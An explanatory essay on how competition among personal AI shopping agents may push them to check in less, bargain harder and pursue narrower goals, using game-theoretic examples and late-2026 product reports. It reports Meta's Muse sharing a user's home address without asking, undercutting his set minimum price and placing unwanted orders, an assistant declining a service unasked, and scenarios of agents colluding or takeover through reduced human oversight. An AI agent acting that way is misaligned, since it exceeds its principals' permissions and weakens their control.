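# Competition among personal AI agents and the interests of the people they represent

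## Personal AI agents and the worry about competition between them

A personal AI agent is software that acts for one person in dealings with others. It can look for goods, compare offers, write to sellers, haggle and pay, often while its user is doing something else. Earlier chatbots answered a prompt and stopped, whereas an agent runs in a loop, taking steps towards a goal. Technology companies began releasing such agents to millions of consumers in the second half of 2026. Economists had already started to ask what happens to prices and bargains when both sides of a deal have an agent.

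### A bicycle sale

Suppose Nadia wants to sell a used bicycle, Tom wants to buy one, and each hands the job to an agent. Nadia would accept anything above $120 and Tom would pay up to $200, but neither knows the other's limit. The agents find each other, exchange a few messages and settle on a price, perhaps within seconds.

Nadia and Tom are the *principals*, the people the agents act for. The company that builds or runs an agent is its *provider*. A *check-in* is a point where the agent stops to ask its principal before going on. Nadia's agent might check in before accepting $140 or telling anyone where she lives. *Toughness* means demanding more and conceding less than the principal would if bargaining in person. Nadia might sell the bicycle for $130 when face to face with a student short of money, while a tough agent would hold out for $180 and risk losing the sale.

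Nadia also cares about more than the price. She would rather not drive a hard bargain with a neighbour, and she does not want strangers at her door after dark. *Fidelity* is how closely the agent's conduct matches what she would want on reflection, including wishes like these about fairness and relationships. *Narrowing* happens when the agent's goals shrink to the part of her interests that somebody measures or rewards, which in a sale is usually the price. An agent can work only for Nadia, follow her instructions exactly and still show poor fidelity, because all she typed was "get me a good price".

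Something close to this happened in Toronto in late September 2026, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's agent Muse run his listings on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted an offer for a keyboard, agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address without checking with him. The keyboard was listed at CA$15, according to Robb's screenshots, which NDTV Profit described in *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*. The buyer waited outside from about 9:15 to 9:38 in the evening, received an automatic message saying that Robb was there, and left him a negative rating. Robb had granted Muse an "always allow" permission, and his pickup address was in his Marketplace profile, but he had assumed that the agent would still ask him first.

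### Consumer agents in late 2026

In September 2026, Meta released Muse, a personal AI agent, in the United States. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says the agent can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate, and lists selling a car for more and lowering a bill among its uses. Muse asks its user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, but Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* notes that it completes "low-risk" tasks without approval. By November, Muse had more than 10 million users by Meta's count and could call businesses for paying subscribers, according to Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026). A Meta employee said his Muse waited on hold for 15 minutes to ask a Volvo dealership about its next free appointment.

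OpenAI announced its always-on agents, called dots, on 29 September. *OpenAI's Dots explained*, in The Indian Express, listed Instinct, SpaceXAI's Grok Bot and Microsoft's Autopilot among the other entrants in a crowded market. At the start of December, OpenAI made dots available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. Its announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, gives examples such as looking for a better internet deal and claiming a refund on a television whose price has dropped $300 since the user bought it. The user approves every purchase. According to the same announcement, dots are now less likely to ask for permission the user has already given. A provider can therefore change how often its agents check in with users from one release to the next.

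What these agents can do depends partly on the businesses they deal with. Inside Retail's *Who makes the cut when Meta’s Muse AI goes shopping?* reports that Walmart lets Muse fill a basket and pay, while Amazon has blocked it since September. The article also describes an Australian executive who asked her AI assistant to book a hair appointment. The assistant made the booking and told her it had declined a $76.50 cut and trim, a decision she had not asked it to make. Most people would welcome that, but it is a small example of an agent deciding what its principal would want to spend without checking with her.

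### The hopeful case

The case for personal agents starts with *transaction costs*, the economists' term for the costs of using a market, including learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that such costs shape how people organise economic life. Much of the cost is human time. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents could do this work very cheaply. An agent can collect many quotes at once and follow up on each. It can also take on jobs that people would otherwise not attempt, such as getting a sink repaired when finding the parts, a plumber and an appointment would take more effort than the repair is worth.

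People who seldom bargain may gain the most. A family buys a house perhaps once a decade, from professionals who sell houses every week. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent drawing on millions of past transactions could give that family the negotiating power of a frequent trader. Agents can also be more patient than people. In standard bargaining models, each side wants to finish quickly because human attention is scarce, but an agent can open talks in January about a holiday rental for the summer of the following year and keep many such talks going. Firms would also find it harder to profit from customers picking the wrong phone contract if agents did the picking.

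Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* extends the idea well beyond shopping. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity. He imagines a personal agent as a "fiduciary extension of yourself", a representative with a duty to act in its principal's interest. In one example, the agent of a parent whose child has asthma quotes a price for a diesel lorry to use the street, and the lorry's agent either pays or takes another route. In another, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly and name a joint price for accepting a factory's extra emissions. Today the cost of organising would usually prevent such deals. Krier thinks negotiations that now take $10,000 in legal fees might one day cost pennies, and he proposes that governments or charities pay for basic agents for poorer people. Obadia (2026), writing for the British research agency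 ARIA, likewise foresees agents as "our faithful representatives" that negotiate cheaply.

The writers hedge these forecasts. Krier accepts that easy bargaining does not settle who holds which rights at the outset, and that a poor farmer may sell the right to pollute his land for a low price because he needs the cash. Shahidi and colleagues call the net effect on welfare an open empirical question. Still, the basic mechanism is sound. If Nadia's agent finds a buyer she would never have found herself, she and the buyer both gain, and nobody has to lose.

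### The worry as an argument

Competition among personal AI agents should make them useful, but it could also push them in a direction their principals do not want. The argument for this worry has five premises.

1. Agents differ in how often they ask their principals, how tough they are and how broad their goals are.
2. Agents that ask less, push harder and aim more narrowly get better results against rivals.
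3. Users and providers move towards the agents with better results.
4. Those results omit part of what principals care about.
5. Much of one principal's gain is another's loss, so when everyone moves, few gain.

The worry about competition between personal AI agents is that people each make choices that seem sensible to them, yet end up with agents that serve them worse than the ones they started with.

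The bicycle example can be worked through with invented figures. Nadia will accept no less than $120 and Tom will pay no more than $200, so there is $80 to share. Two moderate agents settle on $160, and each principal gains $40. If only Nadia switches to a tougher agent, the price rises to $175, which gives her $55 and Tom $25. If Tom then switches too, the price returns to $160 and each gains $40 again. Suppose, though, that using a tough agent that rarely asks leaves its principal $10 worse off in ways the price doesn't reflect, such as ill feeling with a neighbour. Nadia still does better by switching, whatever Tom does: she gets $45 instead of $40 if his agent is moderate, and $30 instead of $25 if it is tough. The same is true for Tom, so both switch, and each ends up with $30 instead of the original $40.

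If the omitted cost is $20 rather than $10, switching leaves Nadia worse off even when she is the only one to do it, so she will switch only if she overlooks that cost. The argument therefore covers two situations. In the first, people see the full cost and are still right to switch, given what others may do. Telling them more would not help; they need a rule or agreement that binds both sides. In the second, people misjudge the cost, and better information might be enough.

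Both situations can arise even if every negotiation ends in a deal. But two tough agents might reach an *impasse*, meaning that they fail to agree even though some deal would have left both sides better off, and then the whole $80 is lost. Impasses make the outcome worse, but they also count against the second premise, because an agent that keeps losing sales will soon stop looking like a good one. Finding out whether tough agents do better on balance takes experiments such as Anthropic's Project Deal, in which AI agents traded on people's behalf.

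Some of the premises already have support. The first is visible in the products. Meta exempts low-risk tasks from approval, OpenAI has cut back on repeated requests for permission, and Robb could switch off check-ins for his listings without quite realising it. On the fourth, Shahidi and colleagues point out that people cannot fully state their preferences, and that this gets harder the more things they care about. They treat selling a house as the simple case, because the owner wants a high price and a quick sale, and buying one as the hard case, because the buyer has dozens of considerations. Robb's keyboard suggests that selling can be complicated too, since he cared about who had his address, which a record of price and speed would not have shown.

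The fifth premise holds for some parts of a deal and not for others. Within the price range both sides would accept, every extra dollar for Nadia is a dollar less for Tom, but both gain from discovering that they can trade at all. Job applications fall in between. Cheap AI help makes it sensible for each applicant to apply more widely, but the number of jobs stays the same. Shahidi and colleagues cite reports from many firms of several times more applications than in earlier years, and use the example to show that a choice can be rational for each person and still produce a poor result overall.

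The closest academic statement of the worry comes from Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*. They describe a two-stage game in which people choose their agents' goals and the agents then bargain over the gains from trade. An AI agent's goals are, in principle, much easier to set than a human negotiator's. Hadfield and Koh warn that this freedom could lead to a "race to the bottom" in which bargaining destroys part of the gains, though they do not derive this result from a model. *AI Mediators* (2026), a position paper, also treats the design of agents as a strategic game. It argues for using mediation to steer that game towards social welfare, with automated bargaining as its worked case. A column in The Business Times, *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, carries a warning of a costly arms race between shoppers and businesses.

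Krier and those who worry about competition both accept the third premise, that users will drop a bad agent for a better one. Krier draws a hopeful conclusion from it, expecting competition to be the main force that makes agents loyal. They disagree about whether users can see everything that makes an agent better, and about how much of the benefit comes at someone else's expense.

### Two neighbouring worries

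An agent may also fail its principal by not following instructions. Muse suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum price he had set for another item, and Meta acknowledged the error. For a report that The Straits Times published as *Not a-Muse-d!*, Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse, including messages about product orders they had never placed. Meta called the examples isolated incidents. Providers have every reason to fix product faults like these.

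The agent could also quietly serve its provider, for instance by steering purchases towards companies that pay the provider. Digiday reported in *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant* that OpenAI has not ruled out advertising in dots.

The worry about competition remains even if neither of these things happens. Nadia's agent may obey every instruction, take no money from anyone and report truthfully on what it did. She may have had a good reason to choose a tough agent, since Tom might have one. A more obedient agent would carry out that choice more reliably, and if Tom reasons the same way, both still end up with $30.

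## How a market selects among agents

The third premise of the worry is that users and providers move towards agents that get better results. If agents that hold out for a high price earn more for their users, and people notice, such agents will become more common, even if nobody planned it and no user wanted bargaining in general to get tougher. *Selection* is when some kinds of agent become more common because users, providers or training favour their results.

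Selection is a term from biology, but it does not require genes. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin to AI agents. Agents must differ from one another. Some kinds must spread faster than others, which for products means being adopted at a higher rate. Later agents must also resemble earlier ones, so that a trait persists once it has spread. If any of these conditions is missing, selection stops. For instance, if every agent bargained alike, users could not choose among them by how they bargain.

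Personal agents already differ, and their traits readily persist from one version to the next because providers build each version on the last and can copy software exactly. Hendrycks adds that even a model trained from scratch inherits designs, data and training methods that worked before. The open question is whether adoption depends on how well an agent bargains.

### Three routes

Users can switch agents. If Nadia's friend sells a similar bicycle for $30 more with another company's agent, Nadia may move to that company. Selection through switching is slow and unreliable, because she sells a bicycle only every few years and never learns what a different agent would have got from the same buyer.

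Users can also keep their agent and copy instructions that worked for somebody else, such as "never accept the first offer". Copying is free, and an instruction can spread in an afternoon. Imitation has a long history in economic theory. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory by Armen Alchian*, a summary by the International Center for Law & Economics, lists imitation, along with innovation, as an economic counterpart of natural selection.

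Finally, providers can train agents on the results they get. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes people as selecting among AI systems both by training them on human feedback and by favouring some models over others. If a provider rewards its model for getting good prices, every user's agent may bargain harder in the next release, without Nadia having to decide anything.

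Consumer agents like Muse have been on sale for only about three months, too short a time to see which of these routes matters most, but older software gives some idea. In Hendrycks's example of web browsers, people switched to Google's Chrome as it gained features, and Microsoft eventually copied it by building its own new browser on Chrome's underlying technology.

### Hard and soft agents

Suppose agents meet in random pairs to divide $100, and neither knows what kind of agent it is facing. Two soft agents take $50 each. A hard agent facing a soft one gets $70 and leaves $30. Two hard agents split the money evenly if they agree, but they agree only 40% of the time, so each averages $20.

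When every agent is soft, the first user to switch to a hard one gets $70 instead of $50. Others follow, and hard agents start to meet each other. If *h* is the share of hard agents, the average earnings are:

- soft agent: 50(1 − *h*) + 30*h* = 50 − 20*h*
- hard agent: 70(1 − *h*) + 20*h* = 70 − 50*h*

When one in ten agents is hard, hard agents average $65 and soft ones $48. When half are hard, the averages are $45 and $40. The two averages are equal, at about $36.70, when two thirds of agents are hard. Above that share, soft agents do better, so users switch back to them. When nine in ten are hard, for example, soft agents average $32 and hard ones $25. Two thirds is therefore an *equilibrium*, a state in which no one gains by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. The average user now gets about $36.70 instead of $50, because more than a quarter of all negotiations end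 without a deal.

Now suppose that two hard agents agree 80% of the time and so average $40 each. A hard agent then earns 70 − 30*h*, which is more than a soft agent earns, whatever the value of *h*. Hard agents replace all the soft ones, and everyone ends up with $40.

| How often two hard agents agree | Average for each of them | Final share of hard agents | Average for all users |
|---|---|---|---|
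| Never | $0 | 40% | $42.00 |
| 40% | $20 | 67% | $36.70 |
| 60% | $30 | 100% | $30.00 |
| 80% | $40 | 100% | $40.00 |

A soft agent gets $30 from a hard one. If two hard agents average less than that when they meet, a soft agent earns more than a hard one in a market full of hard agents, so some soft agents survive. Costly impasses between hard agents therefore limit how far hard bargaining spreads. Biologists call this pattern the hawk–dove game. In the bicycle sale, by contrast, two hard agents always closed the deal, which is why both Nadia and Tom switched.

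The table also shows that making agents better at closing deals can leave users worse off. As hard agents go from never agreeing with each other to agreeing 60% of the time, the average user's earnings fall from $42 to $30. A smaller share of bargains between hard agents fail, but there are many more of these bargains because hard agents replace soft ones. Improvement starts to help users only once the soft agents are gone.

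All of this assumes that people count failed deals. Suppose they boast about completed sales and keep quiet about the ones that fell through. A hard agent's completed deals bring in $70 against a soft agent and $50 against another hard one. A soft agent's bring in $50 against another soft agent and $30 against a hard one, so hard agents always look better. If two hard agents agree only 40% of the time, the whole market still turns hard and everyone averages $20. This seems especially likely when people copy each other's instructions, since few people post a prompt that lost them a buyer.

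Which agents spread depends on the payoffs, so selection need not favour tough ones. When agents divide a fixed sum, a tough agent can exploit a soft one. But Han and colleagues discuss games in which a group must reach a shared target or risk a loss, and an evolutionary model in which delegating the decision to a ready-made agent turned out best in the long run. They also report that in another model, players cooperated less once they saw automated partners as cooperative enough.

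### From firms to AI systems

Economists used this kind of reasoning long before AI agents existed. Blume and Easley (2007) note in *Market Competition and Selection* that most economic models assume firms maximise profit with full knowledge of their technology and prices. Real managers know far less. Alchian (1950) proposed in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that economists could drop this assumption, because the economic system selects the firms that happen to suit its conditions. Firms survive if they make money and disappear if they lose it, whatever their owners intended.

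Milton Friedman went further in his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics". He argued that firms could behave *as if* they maximised profit even if they ran on habit or chance, because those that fell short would lose resources to the others. On Friedman's view, only the best earners last, whereas Alchian wrote that "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success", in a passage quoted at the start of the Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023). On Alchian's view, a personal agent only needs to do well enough, which leaves room for one that is lenient with the neighbours.

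Hendrycks applies the argument to AI and draws a much darker conclusion, that selection will favour selfish systems and could cause humanity to lose control of its future. His account of delegation is more modest and easier to assess. At first, people check an AI system's work carefully. After months without a correction, they drop the checks to save time. A company that used to write detailed briefs for its advertising system may now just tell it to produce another campaign like the last one. Firms that hand over decisions in this way gain ground on firms that refuse.

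He also argues that agents with weaker constraints will generally outperform those with stronger ones. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option open to an agent told "don't break the law", and more. The argument holds for a single decision in which nobody reacts, but extending it to bargaining requires further argument, because the other side reacts and two agents that are both free to hold out may end up with nothing.

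*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several versions of a related story, in which companies automate their management and those that automate less fall behind. "Multipolar" means that many powerful systems exist, with none in charge. In one version managers are automated first, in another engineers are, and in a third the banks also automate to keep up. In every version, people lose control and eventually go extinct. Critch argues that competitive pressure works like a control loop, so changing one company or one AI system may not alter the outcome. He recommends reducing the pressure as well as improving the individual systems.

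In a later exchange about the post, Critch gave an example closely related to check-ins. A company's board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct its course. The board finds that these meetings slow the company down and tells the system to go ahead without them. The system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, and the board accepts this because rival boards have done the same. The system obeys throughout, and every board would prefer that they all slowed down.

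*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about the economy as a whole. Its authors expect AI to make faster and better decisions about investment and supplies, which would put companies that insist on strict human oversight at a serious disadvantage. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The argument about personal agents depends on much less progress, since agents can already haggle over the price of a keyboard.

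A company that keeps losing to its rivals closes, but Nadia only sells her bicycle for $20 less, and she can keep the same agent if she likes it. Selection among personal agents therefore works mainly through people deciding to switch, and the pressure on most people is weaker than on these companies. It will be stronger on a freelancer who negotiates every fee, or on someone who lives by reselling furniture.

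Kulveit and colleagues also describe how customs and ideas that badly harmed the communities holding them tended to die out with those communities, which limited the damage. They fear that AI will weaken this limit in culture, as ideas come to depend less on people. A similar limit still applies to personal agents because they depend on human users. An agent that keeps losing its user's sales harms its own prospects, as in the hard and soft example.

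### Why selection may be weaker than it looks

People choose agents on purpose, and they can care about more than winnings. Suppose using a hard agent bothers its user as much as losing $5 would. With the original payoffs, in which two hard agents average $20, the final share of hard agents drops from two thirds to one half. If using one bothers people as much as losing $20 would, hard agents never spread. A fairly small dislike of toughness can have a large effect if people act on it.

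People who mind how their agent treats others can act on that only if they know what it did. Nadia sees the $175 in her account but may not see the message that made a student feel cheated. Hendrycks points out that an agent can win users by appearing useful as well as by being useful. People who mind less will also adopt agents that bargain hard first, and those who do mind will then get $30 from dealing with these early adopters, instead of the $50 they used to get from dealing with one another.

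Hadfield and Koh describe an extreme case from a model by Ely and Szentes, in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than they should. If buyers cannot reliably tell the mutants from other machines, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. No consumer market looks like this, but the result depends on how well buyers can tell machines apart, and a user who sees only the final price has little basis for telling one agent from another.

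Markets also leave slack, as Alchian's wording suggests. Someone may choose an agent because it handles email well and came with the phone, and never compare how it bargains. Such slack can last a long time. Hendrycks recounts that Microsoft required its Internet Explorer browser for some websites and prevented users from removing it, and that the browser gained a reputation for being slow and insecure. Microsoft did not issue the final version until 2022. Slack protects a gentle agent in the same way, but it would protect a needlessly tough one just as well. It also does little to stop users from copying instructions, because they can do that without switching products.

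Companies build their products on a small number of *base models*, which are large general models. If a few of these serve nearly everyone, people's agents will differ mainly because the underlying models differ. Experiments with AI agents suggest that the model matters more than the instructions. The market would then have only a handful of types to select among, and each change would affect millions of people at once.

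A large provider would also have a reason for restraint. Suppose all agents are soft and one provider considers making all of its own hard. With a fifth of the market, its agents would mostly meet soft ones, and its users would average $60 instead of $50. With three fifths, its agents would mostly meet each other, and its users would average $40. On these figures, the change would benefit the provider's users only if it had less than 40% of the market.

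This reassurance has limits, because a provider's agents might learn to recognise one another and bargain softly among themselves but hard with everyone else. Users would then have a reason to join the biggest network, and the remaining soft agents would do worse. Hadfield and Koh also suggest that a company supplying agents to competing sellers could provide ones that keep prices high, a form of "backdoor collusion". More generally, they observe that an agent's value to one buyer depends on which agents other buyers have. A provider's market share therefore affects how well its agents perform, as well as how much money it makes.

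### Whether good aims carry a lasting cost

The most general reply to arguments from selection is that decent people can copy whatever works. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out a version of this reply in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that if an AI with aims unlike ours could use some strategy to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could gain about as much with an analogous strategy. Christiano offered this as a premise for arguments about AI and discussed ways it might fail.

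In a bargain over a bicycle, whether the assumption holds depends on the kind of good aim involved. If Nadia wants the money for a food bank and Tom wants it for a games console, her generosity doesn't weaken her bargaining position. Her agent can be as tough as his, and she can give away what it wins. But if she wants to avoid driving a hard bargain with a student, her agent can't use the tough strategy without giving up what she cares about. The assumption therefore works for aims about how to use the winnings but not for aims about how to get them, which include most wishes about fairness and relationships.

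Wei Dai, replying to Christiano, argued that obedience itself creates a related difficulty. People make mistakes about what will serve their goals, and an AI system that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that works out what its user really wants and plans for that. Christiano answered that he had in mind the preferences a user would have on reflection. His example of an instruction was roughly "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it", which leaves the system free to plan. This reduces the disadvantage of deference, but a system that stops to ask while its user is asleep can still lose a purchase to another buyer.

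In a 2025 talk, "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that people often conflate. In the first, competition leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative would, as in an arms race, so they all have a reason to agree to stop. In the second, good values are themselves a handicap. A person who will not lie is at a disadvantage against one who will, and a cautious agent may lose to a reckless one. Agreement may be impossible in this second case because the rival may be content with how things are going. Carlsmith is optimistic that coordination can solve many problems of the first kind, and he thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways.

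Hard and soft agents can present both problems at different times. While hard agents are rare, their users average close to $70 and would reject a rule that made every agent soft and gave everyone $50. Once more than 40% of agents are hard, even their users average less than $50 and would gain from such a rule. Carlsmith is concerned with the very long run, in which a small handicap might compound over centuries. A person who gives up $10 on a bicycle to stay on good terms with a neighbour faces no such compounding loss, and can keep doing so as long as she thinks it is worth the money.

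## Why people may choose agents tougher than themselves

The example of hard and soft agents assumes that a hard agent takes $70 of every $100 from a soft one. Game theorists explain why this might happen. If an agent visibly cannot give way, the other side must choose between a poor deal and no deal. The worry's second premise, that agents which push harder do better against rivals, depends largely on this idea.

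### A representative who cannot concede

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) examined the part of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other. Each side there knows that the other would rather give way than leave without a deal. Schelling concluded that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

His main example is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer can insist that he will go no higher, but the seller has no reason to believe him. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in all, so he would refuse it. A seller who sees the bet can only take $16,000 or keep the house.

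An agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. If a company's board has authorised its buyer to spend at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, the buyer cannot pay more. Schelling also pointed out that an agent may have its own reasons to stand firm. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he had these ideas as a graduate student and then constantly saw them in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

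Suppose a buyer values a desk at $100 and a carpenter can make it for $60. If they bargain directly and split the difference, they settle on $80 and each gains $20. Now suppose the buyer sends an agent that cannot pay more than $80, and the carpenter can see this limit. The possible prices now run from $60 to $80, so splitting the difference gives $70. The buyer gains $30 and the carpenter $10. The cap saves the buyer $10 even though it equals the price they would have agreed on without it.

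The carpenter can do the same. A visible floor of $80 against a buyer with no cap moves the price to $90. If the buyer also has a cap of $80, the price returns to $80. But if each tries to get slightly more, with the buyer's cap at $75 and the carpenter's floor at $85, no price satisfies both agents, so the deal fails and the whole $40 of value is lost.

A buyer who can see the carpenter's floor avoids this by setting a cap to match it, but one who has to choose a cap in advance must guess. Suppose some carpenters have a floor of $80 and the rest have none. A cap of $80 gains the buyer $30 from a carpenter without a floor and $20 from a carpenter with one. A cap of $70 gains $35 from a carpenter without a floor and nothing from a carpenter with one. The lower cap does better on average if fewer than one carpenter in five has a floor, so buyers who expect few carpenters to have floors will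 be more willing to risk it.

Schelling described the same danger in bargaining by post. Each side may sign a final offer before the other's letter arrives, and then neither can back down. People who set their agents' limits in advance are in a similar position. Still, an impasse is not inevitable. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models bargainers who are penalized for retreating from their demands, and finds that those familiar with each other agree immediately. But his model also has equilibria with delay, and the agents in most online sales represent strangers.

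A cap is also less useful when the carpenter has other customers. If someone else will pay $78, a buyer with a cap of $75 loses the desk.

### Two firms and their managers

In the 1980s, economists applied Schelling's idea to companies, treating owners as principals and managers as their agents. John Vickers published such a model in 1985. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), Fershtman and Judd asked what owners who care only about profit would pay their managers to do. They found that when a firm has a few rivals, its owner will almost never tell the manager simply to maximise profit. *Strategic delegation* means choosing a representative whose aims differ from one's own because this changes how the other side behaves.

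Suppose two firms make the same product. The price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units they make, and each unit costs $10. If the firms make *q*₁ and *q*₂ units, firm 1's profit is (90 − *q*₁ − *q*₂) × *q*₁. For any given *q*₂, this is highest when

- *q*₁ = (90 − *q*₂) / 2

and the same rule holds for firm 2 with the numbers swapped. Both rules hold only if each firm makes 30 units. The price is then $40, and each firm earns $30 on each of 30 units, or $900.

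Firm 1's owner now rewards the manager for profit plus an extra $18 for every unit sold. The owner lowers the manager's basic salary to match, so the firm's total pay bill stays the same. The manager behaves as if each unit cost $18 less to make, and the two rules become

- *q*₁ = (108 − *q*₂) / 2
- *q*₂ = (90 − *q*₁) / 2

Firm 1 makes 42 units and firm 2 makes 24. The price falls to $34, which leaves a profit of $24 on each unit, so firm 1 earns $1,008 and firm 2 earns $576.

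Firm 1's owner gains only because firm 2's manager expects firm 1 to produce more and cuts back. Otherwise, a manager who is too keen on sales would reduce profit. If firm 2 had gone on making 30 units, firm 1's manager would have made 39, the price would have dropped to $31, and firm 1 would have earned only $819.

Firm 2's owner can offer the same bonus. Each firm then makes 36 units, the price is $28, and each earns $18 per unit, or $648 in total.

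| | Firm 2 pays no bonus | Firm 2 pays the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 pays no bonus** | Firm 1: $900; firm 2: $900 | Firm 1: $576; firm 2: $1,008 |
| **Firm 1 pays the bonus** | Firm 1: $1,008; firm 2: $576 | Firm 1: $648; firm 2: $648 |

If firm 2 pays no bonus, firm 1's owner earns $1,008 with a bonus and $900 without. If firm 2 pays one, firm 1's owner earns $648 with a bonus and $576 without. Paying the bonus is better for each owner either way, so both pay it and each earns $252 less than if neither had. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player has one choice that is best whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither made it. When both bonuses are $18, neither owner can gain by changing their own. In Fershtman and Judd's terms, each owner rewards sales revenue and penalises profit.

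The owners are worse off, but their customers gain. Total output rises from 60 units to 72, and the price falls from $40 to $28. The buyers' gain, which is the difference between what they would be willing to pay and what they do pay, rises by $792, from $1,800 to $2,592, while the two firms together lose $504. A rule against such bonuses would therefore help the owners and hurt everybody who buys from them. By contrast, nobody gains when two agents fail to agree over a desk.

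Fanti, Gori and Sodini, in *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, found that the dilemma can disappear if managers bargain with owners over their contracts. This is unlikely to help with personal agents, since software does not negotiate its pay. The number of competitors matters more. Fershtman and Judd prove that as the number of firms grows, owners return to rewarding profit alone, because one firm among hundreds cannot change what the others do. The strategic reason for choosing a tough agent is therefore strongest where a few rivals watch each other, or where two people bargain one to one.

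### When a softer agent pays

Fershtman and Judd also show that the result reverses if firms compete by setting prices. Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical products. Each firm's unit sales equal 76 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, and a unit again costs $10. If both managers pursue profit, each firm charges $32, sells 44 units and earns $968. If each owner instead takes $3 off the manager's reward for every unit sold, the managers become less eager to sell, and each firm charges $34, sells 42 units and earns $1,008.

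Each owner prefers this softer manager whatever the other does. If only firm 1 has one, it charges $33.60 and its rival raises its price to $32.40 in response. Firm 1's profit rises to about $972 and its rival's to about $1,004. If both have one, each earns $1,008. The owners face no dilemma this time, but every customer pays $2 more. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also found that delegation makes firms that choose quantities behave more competitively and firms that choose prices behave more as if they were colluding.

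The reversal comes from how rivals react. When firms compete on quantity, a firm produces less if it expects its rival to produce more, so an owner wants an aggressive manager. When they compete on price, a firm moves its price in the same direction as its rival's, so an owner wants a gentle manager who will keep prices high.

Personal agents can face both situations in a single sale. Suppose Nadia and a neighbour list similar bicycles, and Nadia's agent visibly refuses to sell for less than $180. This is tough on Tom, who wants to buy, but it helps the neighbour, whose agent can now ask for more without losing Tom to a cheaper bicycle. The neighbour then has reason to set a high floor too. Both sellers may earn more than before, so tough selling agents are not necessarily self-defeating. Buyers bear the cost, and the sellers have no reason to want a rule against tough agents.

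### Whether the other side can see the agent's aims

A cap helps the buyer much less if the carpenter doesn't know about it. If the hidden cap is $80, the carpenter proposes $80 as usual, the agent accepts, and the buyer saves nothing. If it is $75, the agent has to turn down $80, and the carpenter may take this for a bluff and hold out, leaving the desk unsold. The bonus also works less well when hidden. If firm 2's manager doesn't know about it and makes the usual 30 units, firm 1 earns $819 instead of $900.

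Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, generalized this. If the contract between principal and agent is hidden, then under certain conditions the game has the same equilibrium outcomes as if the principals had played it themselves. One condition is that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz adds that the conditions usually fail in practice. When they fail, terms that an owner writes for everyday reasons, such as sharing risk with a manager, can also commit the manager. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) has a parallel result for language models that instruct people how to play a game. When the models choose their instructions once, the equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game.

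People can often see that somebody has hired an agent, even if they can't see the contract. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, show why this might be enough to get that person a better offer. In their example, one player, Ann, makes another, Bob, a single offer. A low offer gives her $5 and him $1, a high offer gives her $1 and him $5, and if he refuses, they both get nothing. If Bob answers for himself, he will accept $1, so Ann makes the low offer. If he pays an agent to answer for him, Ann can infer that he told the agent to refuse low offers, because otherwise he would have wasted the fee. She therefore makes the high offer.

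This inference works only because hiring the agent costs Bob something and has no other purpose. Someone who uses a free agent to save an evening of messages reveals nothing about the agent's instructions. Paying for a "hard bargaining" option would reveal more. Fershtman and Kalai (1997) add in *Unobserved Delegation* that the benefit of hidden delegation also depends on whether the parties deal with each other repeatedly and how likely the other side is to find out.

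Visible instructions are not enough if the principal can change them. Schelling noticed that the seller of the house could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. A seller facing an AI agent can simply tell it to ask its principal. Suppose the carpenter rejects $70 and offers the desk for $85. The buyer would rather pay $85 than go without, so if the agent checks in, she raises the cap and loses her advantage. Schelling observed that the person whom messages cannot reach may be in the stronger position. A principal may therefore have a bargaining reason, besides saving time, to want an agent that does not check in.

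### When aims are partly visible

When an agent's incentives are neither fully visible nor completely secret, it matters a great deal how far they depart from the principal's own aims. Suppose firm 1 pays a bonus of $2 per unit instead of $18, and a rival manager who does not see the bonus assumes there isn't one.

| Bonus per unit | Firm 1's profit if the rival sees it | Firm 1's profit if the rival does not | Chance of being seen at which it starts to pay |
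|---|---|---|---|
| None | $900 | $900 | – |
| $2 | $919 | $899 | about 5% |
| $18 | $1,008 | $819 | about 43% |

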